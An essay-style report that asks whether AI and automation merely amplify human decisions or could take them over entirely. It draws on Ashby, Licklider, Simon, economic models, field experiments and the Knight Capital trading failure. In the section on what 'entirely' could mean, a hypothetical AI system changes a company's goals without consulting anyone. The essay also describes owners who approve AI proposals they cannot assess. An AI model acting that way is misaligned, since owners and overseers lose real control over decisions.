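# Technology as an amplifier of human decisions, and when decision-making could pass entirely to machines

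## Levels of decision and the idea of technology as an amplifier

The amplifier view of technology holds that machines multiply the effects of human choices without making the important ones. An excavator moves more earth than a shovel, but a person still decides where to dig. Hardly anyone needed to argue for this view before computers, because earlier tools such as the plough did nothing that resembled choosing. Software now picks routes, prices and search results in enormous numbers, and defenders of the amplifier view reply that people wrote the rules it follows. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that reply harder to defend, because AI systems can now draw up plans and make judgments that used to fall to the people who wrote the rules. Whether decision-making could one day pass entirely to machines depends a good deal on what counts as a decision and what counts as making one.

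### Goals, plans and execution

A high-level decision sets a goal or selects which problem is worth working on. A planning decision then settles the approach and what will count as done. A low-level, or execution, decision settles how to carry out one step of an existing plan.

When the owner of a grocery chain with 40 stores decides to start selling prepared meals, that is a high-level decision. A manager then makes a planning decision by writing a pricing policy that gives each meal a base price and forbids any price more than 10% away from it. Every night a program makes the low-level decisions, resetting prices within that range, so a meal with a base price of $8 may cost anything from $7.20 to $8.80 the next morning. If each store sells 60 kinds of meal, the program makes 2,400 decisions a night, or 876,000 a year, while the owner made one. We can learn almost nothing about who runs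 the chain from this count, and the same caution applies to any measure of the share of decisions that AI makes.

Management scholars have sorted decisions in roughly this way for decades. Robert Anthony's 1964 framework, as Martin summarises it, separates strategic planning, which changes an organisation's objectives, from management control, which ensures that it obtains and uses resources well. Klahr and Leavitt's *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in 1966, added an account of how work moves between the levels. New tasks often reach senior managers in a vague form. The managers make them more definite and pass those that will continue down to people who define them further. Payroll, for example, was once an open problem, but by the time computers appeared it had become a fixed sequence of steps, so a program could replace the clerks. Tasks therefore become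 "low-level", often after a good deal of human thought.

This scheme works only if we first specify whose undertaking we are considering, which here is the chain's. The owner's bank might regard prepared meals as merely a means of repaying a loan, and the program's designers might call the 10% band a goal. Without a fixed point of view, anyone can keep the claim "people still set the goals" true forever by applying the word "goal" to a higher-level decision each time a machine takes over another choice.

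### Formal and real authority

Who makes a decision is a separate matter from its level. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its theory, real authority depends on who has the information, so a boss who knows much less than a subordinate may have the right to overrule them but little basis for doing so. The paper examines how overload, urgency, lenient rules and having several superiors, among other conditions, affect a subordinate's real authority. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the boss loses some control.

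Their subject was people in firms, but the distinction also applies to machines. The chain's manager has delegated the nightly prices, meaning she has given the program power to set them within stated limits. The program has real authority inside the band. She keeps the right to narrow the band or switch the program off, and that right gives her some actual control as long as she looks at the results now and then.

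Now suppose the manager buys an AI system that proposes a whole new pricing policy every month, with forty pages of analysis. If she knows the stores and sends back one proposal in five, she holds both formal and real authority over pricing. If she has only twenty minutes and no figures of her own, she will probably sign. She then keeps her formal authority but loses most of her real authority. A perfect record of approvals would not prove this loss, since she might check every proposal and agree with it. Her real authority depends on whether she could have formed a different judgment, and whether the policy would have changed if she had.

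### Ashby's amplifier

The comparison with an amplifier goes back to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that waiting for a leader clever enough to solve society's problems was hopeless, much as it would have been for the Romans to seek more power by breeding ever stronger slaves. The breakthrough in physical power came when James Watt tapped the forces of nature. A workman of the 1950s had a thousand horsepower at his disposal, though his own muscles produced about a tenth of one.

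To extend the comparison, Ashby needed a quantity to amplify, and he chose selection. Producing possible answers is easy. By his calculation, if one reads the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a binary code, they spell out any given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The difficulty is rejecting the wrong answers. Ashby thought intelligence was, for practical purposes, the power to select appropriately.

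Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its designer, against the objection that it can select only what it was built to select. He gave the example of a factory stoker, who gets no more energy out of his shovel than he puts in, but keeps every wheel in the factory turning because his small effort releases a much larger supply. Selection can work in two stages as well. A gardener selects a sieve, which then picks out the stones, and the directors of a large firm select a personnel manager, who then selects the staff.

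Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who hesitates between two plumbers and picks one makes a one-bit selection. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection.

If the grocery chain's owner weighed eight possible ventures before choosing prepared meals, that decision counts as three bits on this measure. The program chooses among 161 prices for an $8 meal, which is about 7.3 bits, and if the other meals are similar, its decisions total about 17,600 bits every night. This is real amplification, but the measure ignores how important each decision is. A bit counts the same whether it settles entering a business or whether a curry costs $7.95 or $7.96.

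Ashby was ready to leave a surprising amount to the machine. His main example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family income below £500 a year. People would name those conditions, and the machine would search for a form of social organisation that met them. It would work by a kind of veto. Engineers would couple the machine to the economy so that it could come to rest only once the conditions held, and until then it would keep disturbing things at random. Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the homeostat, which searched for a stable state among about 300,000 randomly chosen settings without any designer knowing in advance which would work. He conceded that blind search through every combination could take longer than anyone could wait, but argued that real problems often break into parts. With a thousand components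 of a hundred options each, choosing the components independently cuts the number of trials from 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to 100,000.

This leaves the goal with people and gives the machine both the plan and the execution. So one of the founding texts of the amplifier idea gives machines much more than routine work. One weakness, which Ashby touched on only lightly, is that the human selection covers only the conditions somebody thought to name. A society could meet all three of Ashby's conditions and still be a horrible place to live.

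### Partnership and augmentation

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, gave people a larger role. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected them to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the "routinizable" work in between. People would also handle very improbable situations that no program covered. His evidence was modest and came from an attempt in 1957 to record how he spent his own working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case, it took several hours to convert six sets of measurements into a comparable form, and then only a few seconds for him to see the answer.

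Licklider admitted that he was a sample of one. In the same exercise, he noticed that clerical feasibility had determined, to an embarrassing extent, what he chose to attempt. This complicates a clean division of labour because, if so, tools influence which goals people take up as well as multiplying the effects of goals they already have. For example, a chain that can reprice 2,400 meals overnight may enter a business that a chain with paper labels would never consider.

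Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", he wrote, but he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added. Machines had once extended people, but in some large control systems people had become extensions of the machines, doing whatever engineers had failed to automate. Licklider disliked this arrangement and, adapting a term from an earlier writer called North, called such systems "humanly extended machines".

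Two years after Licklider's paper, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later became famous for his 1968 demonstration of interactive computing, took up Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). His group had first treated the phrase as a joke and rejected it, because they did not think they were making anybody cleverer. Engelbart accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence was in the whole system of a person together with language, artifacts, methods and the training to use them, rather than in the machine, where Ashby had placed it. This system can do what an unaided person could not, although the person's native intelligence does not increase.

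Engelbart thought that a change in one basic capability could affect all the others. To show this, he made a writing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and clumsier, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. If brick-pencils had been the only writing tools, he argued, record-keeping would have developed differently, and so would commerce and government. On this view, a better tool does more than multiply existing abilities, since a better writing tool also leads people to reorganise how they compose and plan. People still set all the purposes in Engelbart's system. He assumed this more than he argued for it, and in 1962 he had little reason to do otherwise.

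### Simon's split and Simon's forecast

Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and early AI, divided the work differently. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he separated programmed decisions, which are repetitive enough for an organisation to have a definite procedure, from nonprogrammed ones, which are new or ill-structured and require judgment. He saw the two as ends of a continuum. Management students still learn this distinction, and LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* describes programmed decisions as recurring ones for which managers can develop rules.

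A decision's level does not determine whether it is programmed or nonprogrammed. If a lorry full of chilled meals breaks down in a snowstorm, somebody faces an execution decision that no procedure covers. The owner's yearly choice of whether to keep the meals business is a higher-level decision, but it may follow a formula. Novelty prevents a decision from being automated only while machines need procedures that people have written in advance, and Simon did not expect that to last.

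In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable of "any work that a man can do". That did not happen by 1980, and writers on AI often cite the line as an example of early hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, found the prediction less extravagant in context. Simon added that comparative advantage would determine how people and machines divided the work. Suppose a machine prices a hundred times as many meals per hour as a clerk and handles twice as many complaints. A company with a limited number of machines would still do best to use them for pricing and have clerks handle complaints. Simon expected people to keep some rough manual work, some nonprogrammed problem solving and some face-to-face service, and to spend more of their time maintaining the system that did the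 daily work.

That list does not include choosing goals as a task reserved for humans. Comparative advantage predicts that people will have something to do, but not that they will be in charge. The RAND Corporation paper *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) made the related point that as the technical problems of programming an activity are solved, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

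Other forecasters were more cautious. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as expecting in 1963 that computers would eventually handle a large fraction of low-level decisions. Three years later, Klahr and Leavitt found that computers had changed many routine jobs but had barely affected those of top managers. They did not regard this as permanent, and thought that programs that search by good but fallible guesses might change upper management as earlier programs had changed lower management.

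### Amplifier or decision-maker

The best-known recent statement of the amplifier view comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped to found Microsoft's research laboratory in India. In *Geek Heresy* (2015) he argued that technology amplifies the human intent and capacity already present. Computers helped in schools with committed teachers and competent administrators, and did little for schools that lacked them. His claim is narrower than Ashby's. Ashby hoped to get out of a machine a power of selection that nobody had put in, whereas Toyama's amplifier has nothing to work on where intent or capacity is missing, and magnifies bad intent as readily as good. It follows that equal access to a tool can widen the gap between strong and weak institutions. (A formal model makes the multiplication exact.)

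The historian Yuval Noah Harari is among those who deny that AI belongs with the technologies that amplify human decisions. In *Nexus* (2024) he argued that AI is an agent, whereas earlier inventions were tools, because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. With the printing press and the atomic bomb, people still had to choose which books to print and which targets to bomb.

Taken literally, the claim covers too many machines. The grocery chain's program makes decisions by itself every night, yet most people would call it a tool. Ashby's homeostat was a box of electrical parts, and it too settled on configurations that its designer had not foreseen. Harari's argument is strongest at higher levels of decision, where an AI system writes the pricing policy or suggests the next line of business, and the people who approve its proposals cannot really assess them. Toyama could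 be right about the nightly prices and Harari about the policy, in the same company at the same time. The dispute is over how far up the levels machines hold real authority, and whether anything stops them from going further.

### What "entirely" could mean

In the mildest sense of decision-making passing to machines, a person still sets the goal and machines do everything needed to carry it out. The owner of the chain chooses to sell prepared meals, and AI systems and robots do the rest, from recipes and suppliers to cooking and pricing. She can look at the result and change her mind. Employees no longer decide anything, but technology still amplifies a human decision, because her choice directs the whole business. Ashby had roughly this in mind.

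Machines could also hold real authority while humans still formally approve every decision. A business owner might approve each new venture and closure, but the proposals would come from a system that has far more information about the business than she does, and she would lack the time and knowledge to refuse them. The company's organisation chart and legal documents would show no change.

Machines could also choose the goals themselves. A system running the chain might calculate that its refrigerated lorries would earn more by carrying other firms' goods, and turn the company into a haulage business without consulting anyone.

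Full handover means that no decision, including the choice of goals, depends in practice on a human. It does not require a situation like the haulage case. If the owner's approval no longer has any real effect at any level, full handover has already happened at that company, even though she keeps all her formal rights. A system that picks new goals by itself does not amount to full handover if the owner understands what it is doing and can stop it.

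## How tools multiply the effect of human judgment

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) offers a mathematical counterpart to Toyama's claim that technology magnifies what people bring to it. The paper models a person who keeps improving a piece of work with a cognitive tool, such as design software or an AI system. Its title comes from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. The model shows which human abilities gain value as tools improve and which lose it. Experiments on Kenyan shopkeepers, student debaters and startup founders provide a rough check on the model.

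### One improvement after another

Suppose the manager of the grocery chain's prepared meals looks for ways to improve the business. In each round she spots an improvement with probability γ. If she does, she puts effort into carrying it out and gains a net benefit M, the expected value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. Then she looks again. The process stops the first time she sees nothing to improve.

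Let V be the value she can expect from the whole process before it starts. With probability γ she earns M and is back where she began, one round later. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of anything that arrives a round later, so this fresh start is worth δV. With probability 1 − γ she gets nothing. Therefore

V = γ(M + δV)

and collecting the V terms on one side gives

V = γM / (1 − δγ).

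If δ is 0.95 and M is one unit, say $10,000, a manager with γ = 0.6 can expect 0.6/0.43, or about 1.40 units, and one with γ = 0.8 can expect 0.8/0.24, or about 3.33. The second manager's chance of finding an improvement in any one round is only a third higher, but each improvement she finds gives her another chance to find one. Without discounting, she makes four improvements on average before she runs out of ideas, and the first manager makes one and a half.

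Now give both of them software that doubles M.

| | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.6 | 1.40 | 2.79 |
| γ = 0.8 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gap | 1.94 | 3.88 |

The gap grows from about $19,400 to $38,800, but the better spotter is still ahead by a factor of 2.4, as before the software arrived. Economists call a tool a complement to an ability when the tool is worth more to people who have more of that ability. A complement doesn't necessarily increase the ratio between people's results.

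The paper's general version gives the first opportunity its own probability, γ₀, so that V = γ₀M / (1 − δγ). It also allows the chance of spotting an opportunity to fall from round to round, because easy improvements tend to be found first. In both cases V is still M times a number that depends on how well the person spots opportunities.

### What tools replace and what they multiply

The net benefit M depends on the worker too:

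M = pαΔ − c

Here Δ is the value of a successful improvement and c is the cost of effort. The probability of success, p, rises with effort and with implementation skill, s, which determines how much a given effort achieves. Payoff judgment, α, is the ability to know which action is best in a given situation. The model represents it as the probability that the worker gets the value of a successful improvement. Opportunity judgment, γ, is the ability to see that something could be started or improved.

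A manager uses opportunity judgment when she notices commuters walking past the chilled shelf at six o'clock. Building a sales forecast for an evening range takes implementation skill. If the forecast shows curry sales halving in a heatwave, she needs payoff judgment to decide whether to cut the price, cook less or switch to salads.

Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool as one that makes success more likely or the work easier for any given effort, while making additional effort less worthwhile. People therefore put less effort into each improvement but are still better off, because the tool would benefit them even if they worked exactly as before.

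Tools replace implementation skill because they do the same job. For its calculations the paper uses a simple case in which p = √(se + θ), where e is effort and θ is the quality of the tool, and each unit of effort costs one unit. A worker who chooses the best level of effort then gets

M = α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s.

The term θ/s is the effort the tool saves a worker with skill s. Doing the tool's share of the work would take θ units of effort at skill 1 and 2θ at skill 0.5, so the tool saves the less skilled worker twice as much effort.

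Opportunity judgment always complements the tool in this model, because a better spotter multiplies any rise in M by a larger number. But "always" depends on γ being the same with and without the tool. The authors mention in a footnote that a tool might raise it. If an AI system suggested improvements well enough to lift the weaker manager's γ from 0.6 to 0.8 and did nothing for her colleague, the gap between them would disappear. This seems to me the model's weakest point when the tool can propose pricing policies and new lines of business. (The paper separately compares a person using a tool with a machine running alone on judgment that people fixed in advance.)

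Payoff judgment, which is knowing how to respond to a correct forecast, complements a tool only if forecasts are correct more often with the tool than without it. A tool improves forecasts directly, but it also leads people to put in less effort, so accuracy can rise or fall overall. Suppose the manager's own forecasts are right 80% of the time. If software and a quick check raise that to 90%, the software is worth more to her the better she is at responding. If she relies on it so heavily that accuracy falls to 75%, it may still be worth having for the hours it saves, but better payoff judgment then reduces its value to her. In the square-root case the two effects cancel exactly, so payoff judgment doesn't affect the tool's value.

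### Why inequality could fall and then rise

If wages follow V, better tools affect inequality in two ways. The saving θ/s goes mostly to weak implementers, which narrows wage gaps. But M also grows as tools improve, and because it multiplies differences in opportunity judgment, this widens the gaps. Agrawal and colleagues show that wage variance can therefore fall at first, then rise once tools pass a certain quality.

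The U appears only if implementation skill varies enough compared with opportunity judgment. Writing Γ for the multiplier γ₀/(1 − δγ) and E for an average across workers, the condition is

E[Γ²] / (E[Γ])² < E[s] × E[1/s].

In a workforce where half the people have γ = 0.6 and half have γ = 0.8, with γ₀ equal to γ, the left side of the condition is about 1.17. If half of each group has skill 1 and half has skill 0.5, the right side is 1.125, so the condition fails and better tools widen the spread of wages from the start. If the weaker skill is 0.4 instead, the right side is 1.225, and inequality falls before it rises. This small change reverses the early prediction, and according to the paper, hardly any empirical work measures these abilities separately.

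The choice of measure also matters, because wages can become more equal in relative terms while their variance grows. The formula is a poor guide to very powerful tools, because it stops applying once a tool is so good that a worker's best choice is to make no effort. Weak implementers reach that point first.

Computers widened wage gaps, while most early studies of AI found narrower gaps in performance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that computers may already be on the rising side of the U and AI still on the falling side. This fits the evidence, but they built their model knowing that evidence. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds a similar fall and rise in many cases of a different model, in which workers decide task by task what to delegate. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) instead estimates that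 AI narrows wage inequality whether progress is slow or rapid, because it simplifies tasks and lets lower-skill workers compete for jobs that were closed to them. Neither side has evidence from an economy where AI has finished developing and spreading.

### Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) studied people running whole businesses, whereas most early experiments gave people a narrow task such as writing a press release. Between May and November 2023, the researchers followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya, many of them in food, clothing or farming. They randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a WhatsApp contact connected to GPT-4, which they had prompted to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other 318 received an online training guide. The researchers surveyed the owners about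 revenue and profit three times before introducing the adviser and four times afterwards.

Otis and colleagues found no significant effect on average. When they split the owners by earlier performance, the bottom half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it, and the top half did perhaps 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After a correction for testing several outcomes, the p-values in the online appendix are 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A lower p-value means that chance is a less plausible explanation.

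Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) reports that every owner received both generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising, and more specific ones. Weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, which often reduced their margins without attracting enough new customers. Among the stronger owners, a cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to people waiting for their cars.

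The researchers concluded that AI "amplifies the role of human judgment" when problems are vague. However, they sorted owners by past results and inferred judgment from what the owners did next. Struggling businesses may have cut prices because they lacked the capital for other options, such as buying gaming equipment. But owners with poor past results also spent more on advertising, which suggests that a shortage of cash does not fully explain their choices.

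Agrawal and colleagues, working from an early version of the study, interpreted it as showing that AI doesn't help the weakest businesses. Their general model can less easily explain an actual loss, because its workers know what an improvement will bring them and would do nothing rather than do harm. Suppose instead that an owner mistakes bad changes for good ones, and each change loses her half a unit. With δ still at 0.95, the same formula gives a loss of 0.70 if her γ is 0.6 and 1.67 if it is 0.8. The more energetic owner loses more, and a tool that doubles the damage per change doubles both losses. Toyama's warning was about bad intent, but these owners did worse with help even though they meant well.

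In the paper's medical example, a physician with good payoff judgment can nearly always match a treatment to a diagnosis, and so will also treat patients whose diagnosis is wrong, which can harm them. Experience does not always protect doctors from a machine's errors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes earlier research in which doctors misdiagnosed more often with faulty AI advice than with none, and the advice misled experienced radiologists as well as novices.

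### Student debaters

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) describes a debating competition held in March and April 2023 for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish institutions. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half of the students received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates. The others could use only conventional internet sources. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored each recorded debate out of 50.

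ChatGPT had no significant effect overall. But among students on merit scholarships, those with ChatGPT averaged 33.75 points, 11.8% more than the 30.2 averaged by those without it. Among the other students, those with ChatGPT scored 1.5% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Only about 15% of the students held scholarships, so the larger figure comes from roughly nine people with ChatGPT and twelve without. Scholarship holders without AI debated no better than other students, which makes the scholarship an odd measure of debating ability. But Roldán-Monés also split the students by their opening-round scores, and again only the top half gained, which makes the finding seem more reliable.

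The judges marked students in five categories. ChatGPT helped students without scholarships to state their position more clearly, but had no significant effect on their other marks. It helped scholarship students improve their rhetoric, their refutation, the credibility of their evidence and the strength of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation skill, which the tool replaced, and that the other categories reflect judgment, which it complemented. This fits their model well, although rhetoric could just as easily count as implementation. Roldán-Monés offers a simpler explanation, that students can't copy and paste an answer in a live debate.

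### Who gains in newer experiments

Some of the best recent evidence suggests that a tool can narrow the differences between people instead of amplifying them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, then asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With an assistant built on GPT-4.1, the difference was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. When participants who had used the assistant then answered questions without it, the less educated group scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the more educated group.

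This task supplied the problem and all the material needed to solve it, so nobody had to notice that something was worth doing. It mainly tested implementation skill, where AI should narrow the gap according to the bicycle model. The same interpretation fits a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, summarised by Cruces and colleagues, in which an AI assistant raised the output of novices and less skilled agents by 30 to 34% but barely changed that of the most experienced. Such experiments do not settle how AI affects pay, because their design leaves out several ways it could affect incomes, as Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*.

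Much of the disagreement seems to come from how much each task leaves the user to decide. *Verified, not generated* (2026) attributes the narrower gaps in performance to cases where AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. In the studies that found wider gaps or harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly finds that a task's ambiguity matters more than its complexity, so AI can level performance on a hard but well-defined task.

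Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, studied the ability to judge AI output more directly. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except large language models. ChatGPT raised scores on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Students who were good at prompting ChatGPT and at filtering and checking its answers gained, while those who were poor at this gained little or did worse. Students rated their own competence in the initial survey, so those ratings may partly reflect confidence. A simple map of the topics to study reduced the spread of results, which suggests that a little structure can make up for some of the missing judgment.

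People may also misjudge how much deciding they do. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 people working with AI, concludes that "experts decide, novices approve". Seven of the 12 novices overstated how involved they would be, and none understated it. With so few participants, this is suggestive at best. The novices resemble a manager who signs a forty-page pricing policy and believes she made the decision.

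All of these studies gave people a task or left them to run an existing business. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) came closer to testing opportunity judgment by trying to improve it at 515 fast-growing startups. Every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A random group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

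The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. One startup, which built a system to classify work, check compliance and price bids, went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme without hiring technical staff.

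In the model's terms, the researchers raised γ without changing the tool, and the gain was large. But because both groups had AI, the experiment cannot show whether spotting opportunities is more valuable with AI than without it, as the model implies. It does show that a few well-chosen examples can improve opportunity judgment, at least for finding uses of AI. If written examples can do that, an AI system with knowledge of the business might do it too, and the founder's advantage in spotting opportunities would then shrink along with her advantage in carrying them out.

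## How rules limit automated low-level decisions

If the grocery chain's nightly prices count as human decisions because people wrote the rules, it matters a lot how well those rules control the program. People limit automated decisions in much the same ways in shops, on stock exchanges and in AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The usual methods are a list of permitted actions, numerical limits, thresholds for referring a case to a person, logs, and a way to stop the system.

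### One price change

Suppose the program is pricing a chicken curry at one store. The base price is $8 and today's price is $7.90. The program can change the price of any of the 60 meals, but it isn't allowed to alter a base price, order stock or take a meal off sale. Sales have been slow, and it calculates a best price of $6.90. A numerical limit keeps the price within 10% of the base price, so the lowest price the program can set is $7.20.

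That is still a large cut for one night. The manager has set a threshold of 50 cents. Any larger change waits for her answer, and the old price stays until she gives it. Unlike a limit, which rules a price out, a threshold only changes who decides. The law requires a person to make some kinds of decision. A lower threshold would give her more say but take more of her time. The program records the old price, the price it calculated, the sales figures it used and her answer. If the prices look badly wrong, she can freeze them in all 40 stores.

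Suppose the tills fail to report one afternoon's sales, and the program treats the missing figures as a collapse in demand. If every meal has a base price of $8 and sold for $7.60 yesterday, the program cuts all 2,400 prices to $7.20. Every new price is inside the band, and every cut is below the 50-cent threshold. At 10,000 meals a day, the mistake costs the chain $4,000 a day until somebody notices. A limit on the total number of cuts, such as 300 a night, would have caught it, but a manager who tests her rules on one curry at a time could easily overlook that.

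### Knight Capital

A much more expensive failure of this kind happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

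Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The customer had already decided what to buy or sell, so the router made only execution decisions. Its software still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once the small orders added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg without it.

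In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to let customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August, orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the market had filled them.

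In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight's own shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days, as Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*.

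Knight had versions of most of the devices in the grocery example, but they were not connected to the orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, but passing it did not block further orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally did not read messages of that type. The main risk screen depended on people watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

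Knight also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, so sensing worked at least in part, but the intervention made things worse.

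### Which controls would have stopped it

The United States already had a rule against this sort of accident. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) lists these as orders that would take the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of trades, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year.

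These controls would have stopped Knight if it had built them properly. Even a firm-wide threshold of $100 million would have cut off the router in under a minute, and a simple comparison of orders entering and leaving the router would have revealed the duplicates. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012, but he did not notice a drafting error that made it confirm only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC 2013).

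Circuit breakers automatically pause trading after a large price move. In 2012 the market-wide breakers triggered only after a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so they were irrelevant to Knight. Single-stock breakers paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved at least 10% within five minutes, according to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*.

Some of these pauses did occur. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that they had helped to limit the impact, in a statement that the law firm CMS quoted in *SEC* (2012). Several exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, wrote to the SEC that prices had not moved far enough for the breakers to halt the activity before it did significant harm (Industry Working Group, 2012). Both statements can be true. By the SEC's count, Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and in 37 of them the price moved more than 10% and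 Knight accounted for over half the trading. Circuit breakers respond to prices, but Knight's main problem was the quantity it had bought and sold.

Since April 2013, exchanges have instead blocked trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. Such a band would probably have prevented the most extreme trades, including some in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. But Knight could have kept buying millions of shares at prices inside the band.

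The Industry Working Group proposed monitoring the firm instead. An exchange would add up the sizes of each broker's net positions, regardless of whether it had bought or sold, and warn the broker as the total neared a set limit. If the total passed the limit, the exchange would stop the broker's trading until an authorised person there confirmed that it could resume. Knight's total would have reached about $6.65 billion. Nearly everyone at an SEC meeting that October supported some kind of "kill switch", according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012).

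Such a limit would have been the best backstop, because it works even if nobody foresees the cause of the trouble. But somebody has to set it low enough to be effective without cutting off a healthy firm on a busy day. Brokers still get this wrong, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable thresholds among its findings.

### One choice, many decisions

The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Automation can have this effect without increasing the average number of mistakes. Suppose clerks set the grocery chain's prices by hand and get 1% of them wrong, or 24 a night, while the program makes no mistakes except on 1% of nights, when a bad rule or faulty data makes all 2,400 prices wrong. The program also averages 24 mistakes a night, but they all happen on three or four nights a year. A faulty rule also tends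 to push every price the same way, whereas some clerks will charge too much and others too little.

A program can also follow a poor policy perfectly. When the manager decides that prices should follow demand, the program applies that policy 876,000 times a year. If customers resent the changing prices and start shopping elsewhere, the log will still show that every decision complied with her policy. The amplifier view describes this case well, because the manager made the mistake and the machine repeated it.

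### Approval prompts and automatic checks

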